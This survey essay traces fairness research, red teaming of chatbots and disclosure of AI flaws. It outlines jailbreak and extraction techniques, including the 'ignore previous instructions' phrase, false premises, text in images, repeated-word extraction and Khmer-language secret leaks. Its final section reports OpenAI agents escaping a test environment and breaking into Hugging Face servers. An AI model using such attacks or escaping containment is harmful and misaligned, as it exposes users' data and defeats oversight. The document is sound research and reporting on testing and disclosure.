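Bender and colleagues brought these concerns to large language models in a 2021 FAccT paper, which was at the centre of a dispute at Google that ended in Gebru's departure. They question the assumption that a very large collection of web text must represent everybody. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a filter that favoured web pages similar to that collection. Google's developers cleaned another widely used collection by dropping every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them about sex. This removed pornography, but Bender and colleagues argue that it also reduced the influence of sites written by and for gay and transgender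 people.

They then describe how such data can cause harm. The model picks up stereotypes and repeats or exaggerates them. Because the text is fluent, readers assume a person meant it, though no one is accountable for it. Some readers feel demeaned, and others adopt the stereotype or believe it more strongly. The text may also end up in the training data of later models. An earlier case from machine translation shows how fluent errors can mislead. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Arabic Facebook post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them".

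The title of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" refers to its claim that a language model strings words together without any reference to meaning. The paper's argument about stereotypes does not depend on this claim, because an insult can do damage whether or not the system understands anything. The paper recommends that developers collect only as much data as they can afford to document, and hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to possible causes. A footnote says this could encourage people to evaluate worst-case performance as well as averages, though it is not specifically concerned with attackers.

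Weidinger and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, cited "Stochastic Parrots" repeatedly when they organised the dangers of language models into 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- leaks of private or dangerous information
- misinformation
- malicious uses, such as fraud and code for cyberattacks
- harms from conversation, such as trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human
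- effects on jobs, unequal access and the environment

Amodei and colleagues had centred AI safety on accidents and listed fairness as a neighbouring concern. The DeepMind taxonomy starts with discrimination, covers attackers under malicious uses, and leaves superintelligence to other literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that ethics research has long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety research mainly tries to anticipate risks from new capabilities. The taxonomy does some of both, marking each risk as "observed" or "anticipated".

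Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues published a shorter version at FAccT in 2022 as *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, drawing on workshops at DeepMind and a literature review.

The workshops were meant to identify risks that had not yet appeared, and the review was meant to fill any gaps. Two years later, *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, started from this taxonomy because the taxonomy and its related papers were among the most cited works the repository's compilers had reviewed.

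### Tests for stereotyped and toxic text

Researchers also built tests for some of these risks. StereoSet measures how strongly a model associates race, gender, religion and profession with stereotypes. HONEST checks how models complete sentences in six languages, and the language models GPT-2 and BERT produced hurtful stereotypes when tested with it. Other researchers gave models harmless prompts, used software to score the continuations for toxicity, and found that some were abusive.

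Some stereotypes show up only across many outputs. One generated story with a male villain is not odd, but many stories with no female villains form a pattern. A security tester can demonstrate a jailbreak with one successful answer, while a fairness tester may need hundreds of samples to show a bias.

The scoring software can be biased too. Bender and colleagues cite evidence that one popular toxicity scorer gave higher scores to sentences that merely mentioned marginalised groups. Weidinger and colleagues warn that tools for removing toxic language more often misclassify what those groups write. A guardrail built on such scores could reduce insults but make the chatbot less useful to the people the guardrail was supposed to protect.

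Developers soon used the tradition's vocabulary in their own safety documents. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists twelve areas of risk, including "Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service" alongside cybersecurity, weapons and "risky emergent behaviors". The shared terms suggest that fairness research influenced the document, though they are weaker evidence than a citation of a particular paper. OpenAI reported that both an early version of GPT-4 and the released version continued to reinforce social biases. It described its new evidence of bias as qualitative, but it measured a 19-percentage-point improvement over the released model's predecessor at avoiding one kind of false statement.

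### Can engineers use any of this?

An engineer might object that this work explains what can go wrong without saying what to build. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, who work in the field, partly agree. They write in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* that turning foresight about harms into rigorous benchmarks "is not straightforward". General-purpose models make the objection stronger. If fairness depends on the setting, as Selbst and colleagues argue, a developer whose model will serve hospitals, schools and banks cannot settle in advance what counts as fair.

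Raman and colleagues accept this and propose requiring companies to gather information rather than achieve specific outcomes. Companies that supply models would disclose whom they supply and study how their design decisions affect fairness, or at least give outsiders enough information to do such research. Companies that build products on those models would disclose information about their users and test for unequal results where the product is used. An inspector could check whether a company had done these things, but not whether the product was fair enough. Raman and colleagues concede that disclosure does not guarantee anyone will act on it.

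The proposal by Raman and colleagues differs from "Stochastic Parrots" on one point. Bender and colleagues put much of their hope in selecting training data carefully, but Raman and colleagues doubt that this can ensure fairness, because researchers still know little about how early design choices affect people once a model is in use.

Numbers can help if they start an inquiry rather than settle it. Selbst and colleagues describe how US employment law uses an 80% guideline for comparing groups' selection rates. A result below the guideline raises the questions of whether the employer's test is relevant to the job and whether an equally good test would discriminate less. Silva and Oduro (2026) point out in *Whose Safety?* that most frontier safety frameworks, in which developers state which dangerous capabilities will trigger which safeguards, have no such trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA's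 framework is an exception, because "unlawful discrimination at scale" triggers a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Developers can therefore write such a requirement, but they still have to choose which groups to compare and how large a gap would start a review.

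## Red teaming: one practice with two origins

Security and fairness researchers both test language models by red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail. The phrase comes from the military and reached AI through computer security. Testers took much of what they look for in a chatbot, such as slurs and stereotypes, from fairness research and social media moderation.

### From war games to chatbots

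In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to this game. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it to American exercises of the Cold War, when red meant the Soviet Union. In both accounts, some officers were assigned to think like the enemy so that their own side would find the flaws in a plan before the enemy did.

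The US National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to test the security of classified systems. Later teams also tried to enter buildings and trick employees into letting them in. VentureBeat's *Legions of DEF CON hackers will attack generative AI models* quotes a definition from the US standards institute, NIST, in which a red team imitates an adversary's attack "against an enterprise's security posture". The target is the whole organisation, including its staff and its ability to notice an intruder.

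With chatbots, red teams usually test what the model writes. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 26 people and observation of three public events, found that most exercises follow the same steps: organisers gather some critical thinkers, give them access to the model, ask them to draw out bad behaviour, and use the results to fix it. Testers call their prompts "attacks", by which they sometimes mean malicious acts and sometimes any stress test, including one for bias or factual errors. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, adopted the broader meaning and listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws a red team should find.

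Cybersecurity red teams are mostly professionals, but AI companies have also used crowdworkers, volunteers and outside specialists for red teaming. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release, mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the industry's term for combating abuse on its platforms.

Fairness researchers already tested other people's products, as the *Gender Shades* audit shows. In 2021 an event at DEF CON, a large annual hacker convention, combined this practice with security testing. AI Village, which runs the convention's AI events, hosted what it calls the first public bias bounty, a contest that rewards people for finding bias much as software companies pay for security bugs.

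### Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic hired 324 American crowdworkers to attack its models. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", also worked on the study, so the alignment community was involved in red teaming early.

Each worker chatted with a model and tried to "make the AI behave badly". At every turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a scoring model that helped make their chatbots safer. They did not define "harmful", because they considered the concept too complex and subjective. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful.

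The workers attacked four kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which. The first was a plain language model. The second was given examples of good behaviour at the start of each conversation. The workers broke it about as easily as the plain model, although the same examples had worked well against a fixed list of test prompts. The third wrote 16 replies and offered only the two least harmful. It was the hardest to break, apparently because it tended to dodge the question. The fourth was trained with human feedback, and larger versions of it were harder to break.

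The method came from security, where people had found that live opponents expose weaknesses that a fixed test misses. The subject matter was closer to that of fairness research. When reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks, discrimination and hate speech were among the five most common topics. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to get harmful computer code, even though the models' training data included Python programs. The workers tried whatever attacks occurred to them, and about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The researchers collected the attacks anonymously, so they could not check whether workers from different backgrounds found different problems.

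They also had trouble telling whether an attack had worked. Three reviewers re-rated attacks on the workers' five-point scale. Agreement among the three reviewers and the original worker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised agreement only to 0.49.

### The public exercise at DEF CON, 2023

In August 2023 AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming contest open to anyone at the DEF CON convention. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that assesses algorithms, built the contest. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight suppliers of models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers' summary in OODA Loop, reports that 2,244 people held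 more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics over two and a half days.

Security culture supplied the venue and the format, a "capture the flag" contest in which players earn points for completing challenges. Some challenges were ordinary security tasks, such as extracting a hidden credit card number, while others came from fairness culture. The organisers based the event on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and AI Village (2023) promised to bring hundreds of students from "overlooked institutions and communities". In the White House post *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) concluded that outside red teaming could find bias and discrimination as well as security risks, though the organisers had not yet finished analysing the results.

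Those results appeared the following year. Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging, and ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives these success rates:

| What the contestant wanted from the chatbot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection, such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise the majority | 40% |
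| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 20% |

More than half of the attempts to get at hidden data also worked. The contestants were trying to cause failures and chose what to submit, so these figures do not measure the failure rate in ordinary use. They also do not allow comparisons between companies, because the organisers did not label the conversations by supplier, and some suppliers provided research models with little safety training while others provided products with extra safeguards.

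The best-known trick, telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. When one contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. People make such mistakes without intending an attack, and the organisers concluded that innocent users can steer a chatbot towards the answer they want to hear.

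The 2024 event was more like routine security work. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes a shift from testing many models with one-off prompts to reporting flaws in a single model. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports 495 participants.

### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 to look for conventional security holes and try to fool machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 such products by October 2024. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security, but it has since increasingly tested for harmful content.

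The team describes each case by the system, the actor, the methods used, the weakness and the impact. This is close to a threat model, except that the actor may be an ordinary user with no bad intentions. The format therefore comes from security, but the team can also use it to record the harms that fairness researchers study.

One of the paper's five case studies is purely about security. A video-processing product relied on an outdated component that let an attacker reach the company's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. Microsoft updated the component and cut it off from the network. Another case involved no attacker. Testers played users in distress, including some who talked of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond. In a third case, a simple attack succeeded. A model that usually refused typed requests for help with illegal acts often complied when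 testers wrote the requests across a picture.

Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate lessons and give no failure rate for the hundred products. They explain why such a rate would be hard to interpret. A tester can usually reproduce a conventional security flaw and judge its severity, but a harmful reply may appear only some of the time, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful.

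### When nobody is attacking

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a secretary talking to a boss, without trying to elicit a stereotype, and gets a female secretary and a male boss. This is not a red-team finding by NIST's definition, because there is no adversary to imitate and nobody has got past the company's defences. Biden's order counted discriminatory outputs as flaws, although it described red teams as using "adversarial methods" to find flaws.

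Microsoft's team tested this situation. It wrote prompts that did not specify people's gender, ran each one 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this work as red teaming. They add that harmful content is "probably worse" when it reaches someone who did not ask for it than when an attacker extracts it.

That is a good reason to include the case, since the company can learn about the problem before its customers do. But one picture of a female secretary or one story with a male villain is not evidence of bias. Testers have to measure the proportion across many pictures, and someone has to decide what proportion would be acceptable.

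The instructions given to red teamers also affect what they find. Anthropic told its workers to provoke the model, so they had little reason to try innocent questions. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes someone typing "good nurses" into an image generator and accidentally getting unsafe images. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, designed an exercise around everyday use. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes how participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries tested four models for cultural stereotypes, in English and in regional languages.

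### Whose test is it?

Gillespie and colleagues would ask who decided that the picture was a problem. They compare red teaming to the early moderation of social media, when companies relied on their own employees to judge what was offensive and underestimated the harm to women and minorities. A more varied group of testers would notice more, but it would also mean asking people to relive their own mistreatment for a company's benefit, sometimes without pay. Outside experts may receive free access to the model or bragging rights instead of money. The essay draws on its authors' earlier research and on the history of moderation, and contains no new data about red teams. All four authors work for Microsoft, though they say they used no internal information.

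Majumdar and colleagues would treat the picture as a symptom. They think AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it, and they want the work to cover seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. A red team would first ask whether the product needed AI at all, and would later examine the training pictures. Selbst and colleagues reached the same question through their "solutionism trap", while Majumdar and colleagues draw on military and security practice. Singh and colleagues also want testers to look at the organisation that builds a model, but both works have authors from one nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, so their agreement is not independent support. A practical difficulty is that a red team responsible for all seven stages would be doing most of a company's risk management. Majumdar and colleagues also admit that cybersecurity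 methods may not work on systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They cite a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams, in which no cyber paper reported an attack on an AI component. The AI papers did not report scanning a system for weaknesses or carrying out the preparatory stage, in which a cyber red team agrees with the system's owner on scope, methods and disclosure.

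Sinha and colleagues place social harms outside the usual concerns of cybersecurity, but advise teams to consult psychologists or sociologists if a test's goals include such risks. On this view, the secretary picture is a finding if the company asked for tests of that kind. From a fairness researcher's standpoint, this is the weakest part of the proposal, because most of the people a stereotype harms are outside the company and have no say in what it asks for.

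They also answer critics who think AI differs too much from other software to share its methods. They reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or in the software around it, and take the easiest way in. This argument is convincing for an email assistant that leaks private messages, but it doesn't apply to the secretary picture, where nobody is attacking the system.

### Effects on the testers

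Testers have to read whatever the model produces, and often have to imagine being a harasser or a trafficker to provoke it. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. Their main evidence comes from content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and from a study that found similar psychological difficulties among moderators, data labellers and red teamers. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) proposed a workshop on the subject in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*. They knew of few, if any, studies of red teaming itself, and noted that non-disclosure agreements often hide the work.

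In Anthropic's early study, reviewers who read other people's attacks gave average ratings of 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, on a scale from 0 to 4. These results are reassuring but limited, since they rest on 49 voluntary responses from a pool of 15 people, who were paid hourly and had daily contact with the researchers. Most of the attackers were instead paid $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, although advisers had recommended paying for time rather than output. To earn money faster, some reused a template that asked for insults about one group after another, which taught the researchers little.

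Companies can give testers warnings, breaks and the right to refuse a topic. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that counselling alone is enough, and object when organisers treat unused on-call therapists as proof that an event was safe. Automation could reduce how much people have to read. Microsoft's team uses software to generate prompts and score replies, but still relies on people to judge whether a reply would be disturbing. Gillespie and colleagues fear that with automation, companies will spend less on looking after the remaining testers.

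### What recent exercises test for

Recent public exercises have mostly tested for misuse and security failures, increasingly in agents, models that can act through tools. In spring 2025 the British AI Security Institute and the testing company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest covering 44 harmful things an agent might do. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and 62,000 successes, or about one in 29. Companies do not disclose all their methods, as *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) notes, so their private testing may have a different emphasis. In criticizing the trend, Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* accepts that stopping determined attackers is important, but objects to letting hypothetical worst cases overshadow harms that are already happening.

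Singapore's exercises moved the same way, from stereotypes to leaks of protected information. The leak tests also revealed a kind of unfairness. In one comparison from IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), testers working in English needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get a secret out of a model. Testers working in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, succeeded immediately by asking whether it knew any special words. IMDA suggests that the model's training data included too little Khmer for it to connect "special words" with the information it was supposed to protect.

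## Disclosure: who is told about a flaw, and when

A tester who gets a chatbot to reveal a secret by asking in Khmer has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the trick warns users, but it also helps anyone who wants the secret. If the tester tells only the company, the company may do nothing. Security researchers argued over this choice for years before most settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after allowing time for a fix.

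### How security researchers reached a compromise

The procedure usually has four steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for the maker to reproduce it.
2. The maker acknowledges the report, checks it and agrees on a timetable with the finder.
3. The maker repairs the flaw and sends out a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, allows 90 days for this.
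4. The finder and the maker publish. The flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that anyone who runs the software can look it up.

In the early 1990s, people who found flaws generally reported them privately to the maker and waited for a repair. Some makers left flaws unrepaired for months, since no customer knew about them. Impatient researchers began publishing full details, sometimes with working attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. They argued that publicity forced makers to act and let customers protect themselves in the meantime. In 2001, after several computer worms had spread through flaws in Microsoft's products, Scott Culp of Microsoft called publishing such details "information anarchy" and blamed it for arming the worms' writers. Coordinated disclosure gives makers the private warning they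 wanted but still lets finders threaten to publish.

That threat seems to work. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated that public disclosure made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Makers still object to particular deadlines. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch, and Microsoft complained that its customers would suffer.

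Some governments have since made the procedure compulsory for some organizations. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reports that US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt the procedure.

### A public audit that borrowed the procedure

Fairness researchers have relied more on the public audit, which names companies to press them to change. The news organisation ProPublica did this in 2016, when it reported that risk-scoring software wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. It also published its data and code so that others could check the result.

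The two habits suit different flaws. Attackers can use the details of a software vulnerability, so early publication puts users in danger. Few people could do much harm with the news that a product misjudges darker-skinned women. Those women are already living with the errors and can't object to a problem they have never heard of, so a long silence mainly protects the company.

Even so, *Gender Shades* gave its targets advance notice. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini explained that the audit had followed a version of the security procedure:

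1. The researchers documented the products' error rates in May 2017.
2. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper, with the company names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and told them when the results would become public.
3. On 9 February 2018 they released the results with the names included, alongside a report in the *New York Times*.
4. They published what the companies had done in the meantime. IBM had produced an updated version, and Buolamwini presented its results with the original ones.

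The companies therefore had just over seven weeks to respond. The researchers did not make publication depend on a finished repair.

In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three products again. They added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The error rates were:

| Product | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
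|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved, most of all on darker-skinned women, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates much like those the named companies had a year earlier. This is good evidence that naming companies helped, but not proof. Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Amazon also objected that the researchers had tested an old version of its product, and that guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising a face.

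The table also suggests that a public audit puts pressure on the companies the auditor happened to choose, while others can carry on unnoticed. A company that knows the test can also improve its score without improving its product equally for everyone. IBM's product still misjudged about one in six darker-skinned women, which a headline about its progress could easily leave out.

### Paying people to find bias

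In 2021, AI Village hosted a bias bounty on a Twitter program that cropped photographs for previews. Users had complained that the program preferred white faces. Twitter had studied the problem itself, largely stopped using the program, and then released the code for contestants to examine.

The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them gradually to see which changes made the program favour them. It tended to favour slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Another entrant found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. Both patterns, like the stereotypes in generated stories, show up only across many examples.

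In 2022 the nonprofit Bias Buccaneers ran a second contest. One of the nonprofit's founders, Rumman Chowdhury, had led the team behind Twitter's contest. The new contest asked people to build a program that labels faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age group, which could help later auditors. The two contests brought in outsiders who would not normally hunt for security bugs. But the program tested in Twitter's contest was mostly out of use, and the 2022 contest tested no company's product, so neither showed how a company would treat an unwelcome report about something it was still selling.

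### Why the procedure fits language models badly

Security researchers carried their deadlines over to chatbots. In 2023 a team including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, many of them at Google DeepMind, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, some with people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. (Carlini later moved to Anthropic, partly over limits on what he could publish.)

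The team warned that blocking this prompt would not repair the flaw, because the model would still have memorised the passages and another prompt might bring them out. A conventional patch removes a programmer's mistake, but Cattell and colleagues point out that a developer may have to retrain a flawed model, change its design or stop offering it for some purpose. Most companies run their models on their own computers and can change them without telling users, so someone who finds a flaw may later be unable to reproduce it or show that it ever existed.

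A single mistake may not count as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. The maker learns very little from one missed email, and even thousands may require only routine retraining. But a reliable method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Some failures, though, are unacceptable even if they happen only once.

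Reports of bias are especially hard to judge. Someone might collect ten posts from one group that Facebook's moderation system wrongly removed, without knowing how often it makes mistakes on other groups' posts. The ten removals may be due to chance rather than bias. But Facebook could also dismiss a correct report by citing overall statistics that outsiders can't check. Cattell and colleagues worry that the public might lose trust in a system that works or keep using one that doesn't.

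CVE defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, which leaves out most complaints about stereotypes. Even attacks on machine learning fit this definition awkwardly. When a security company found a way past Cylance's malware detector, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University issued a note about the flaw, but the flaw got no CVE number. The center helps people who find flaws work with the makers of the affected products.

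One flaw may affect several companies' models. In 2023, researchers used openly available models to develop strings of odd characters that could also break the guardrails of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Someone who finds such a flaw and tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. If several are told, any one that announces a repair early may reveal the flaw before the others have fixed it.

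### New ways to report a flaw

Cattell and colleagues propose replacing "vulnerability" with "flaw", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Developers would first publish a fuller account of what a model is for. Outsiders would report behaviour that departs from that account, and software would try to reproduce the problem. An independent panel would settle disputes. If many people began using the model for something its developers had not planned, that use could become part of the official scope.

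Without this last rule, a developer could avoid a complaint by describing the model narrowly. For example, a company that said nothing about medical advice could claim it wasn't responsible for dangerous answers to patients, no matter how many patients asked.

The 2024 exercise at DEF CON tested part of the scheme on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* reports that participants earned money by showing that the model's documentation needed to change. This partly solves the missing-patch problem, since a clearer warning helps users even when the model stays the same. But the panel that judged the reports came from OLMo's safety programme, so the exercise did not test independent adjudication.

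*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and a group from security, machine learning, law and social science, extends this idea. It proposes standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for testers, company disclosure programmes that accept far more than security bugs, and a shared system that passes reports to everyone who needs them. It counts breaches of an "implicit" policy as flaws, so a harmful behaviour can qualify even if the developer never wrote a rule against it.

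In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a version of the shared system. They first surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three of the systems allow anonymous reports, nine allow the reporter to go public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the form from MITRE, which manages the CVE programme, has 53. Many AI researchers did not know that the companies' reporting channels existed.

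A person using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. A report about a chatbot that gives worse answers in one dialect can therefore go through the same form as a jailbreak, even though it involves no attacker. The reporter fills in as few as six fields and can send the result to many developers, agencies and databases at once, or download it and decide later.

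This should make the first step of coordinated disclosure easier, especially for a flaw in several companies' models. The later steps still depend on the recipients. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. A better form also gives developers no new reason to fix flaws. The paper does not yet measure whether the system leads to more reports or quicker fixes. It is also not independent support for the earlier proposal by Cattell and colleagues, because Avijit Ghosh is a lead author of both papers.

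### Legal protection for outside testers

Finders also need to know that a report won't get them sued. In software security, following the usual disclosure procedure helps them show good faith. AI testers have less certain protection, because their work may break a company's terms of use, and American law makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime.

In 2016 several fairness researchers sued the US government to challenge that law. One was Alan Mislove, who later wrote the White House post on red teaming. The researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination and feared prosecution for breaking the sites' rules. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that merely breaking such rules was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Two years later the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines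 such research in terms of security flaws, so someone who tests a chatbot for stereotypes can rely on it less confidently than someone who tests for data leaks.

A company can also close the tester's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. But when the evidence is itself child sexual abuse material, possessing it or sending it to the developer may be illegal whatever the company has promised. FLARE-AI does not accept these reports and directs the people making them to the proper authorities.

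### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. In the statement, the companies do not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

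This coordinated disclosure lacks some of the usual elements. There was no single maker to tell, because the weaknesses are in mathematics that many products may share. The US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, already provide a repair, but organisations have to install it system by system. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to be several years away but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027, a sign that they take the weaknesses seriously. They have given no date for publishing the details.

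The case for silence is strong while so many systems remain unrepaired, because the details could help an attacker read private traffic. But the statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, secrecy helps only for a limited time, and the value of the arrangement depends on how quickly everyone else switches.

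Everyone else has little information about the flaws. A hospital with old equipment can't tell whether it uses an affected algorithm or how urgently to replace it. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three federal bodies also found no immediate and widespread threat, according to their statement on 2 December. It also reports that a separate notice from the National Security Agency (NSA) that day described a significant threat.

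A government that is told first may also exploit the flaw, a risk that usually doesn't arise with a software maker. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones. It kept a Windows flaw secret for years and used it for spying, until thieves obtained its attack code and others used that code to build the WannaCry worm of 2017. Outsiders can't check how the agency uses what it knows about the new weaknesses, though nothing in the joint statement suggests that it is exploiting them, and the government has publicly urged people to move to safer cryptography.

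### The dismissals at OpenAI

Disclosure rules mostly concern outsiders who report to a company, but a dispute at OpenAI concerned employees who dealt with outsiders. In July 2026 the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI then opened internal records to Redwood Research and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. They reported in late August. In a September letter the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any requests. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to expand outside evaluators' access.

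Less than three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

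Korbak, Balesni and Wang give a different account. Korbak says that OpenAI gave only one reason, the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and gave it only verbally. Balesni reports being told that the problem was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang's case involved an executive's email account. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that Wang had permission to use the account for recruiting, later asked the IT department to remove the access, and reported within minutes having opened a sensitive message by accident. They also deny that any of them leaked information to a news outlet about a kind of model that is harder to monitor.

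The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has described a type of misconduct without saying what each person did. An employer can have good reasons for keeping such details private, but outsiders cannot test the charge without them. The researchers are defending their own reputations, and METR declined to comment to NPR. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation. This fits both accounts, since careful employees could have broken a new rule without realising it, and a company could have punished conduct that nobody had clearly forbidden.

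Neither the security procedure nor the public audit covers what an employee may tell an evaluator whom the company has invited in, so that depends on contracts and company policies. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for the model gpt-oss-120b under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve METR's published account. Such terms can keep trade secrets and dangerous technical details out of print, but they also leave readers unsure whether the company removed something embarrassing, although METR did disclose the condition. Fairness researchers inside companies have faced similar control over what they publish, as the dispute at Google over "Stochastic Parrots" showed.

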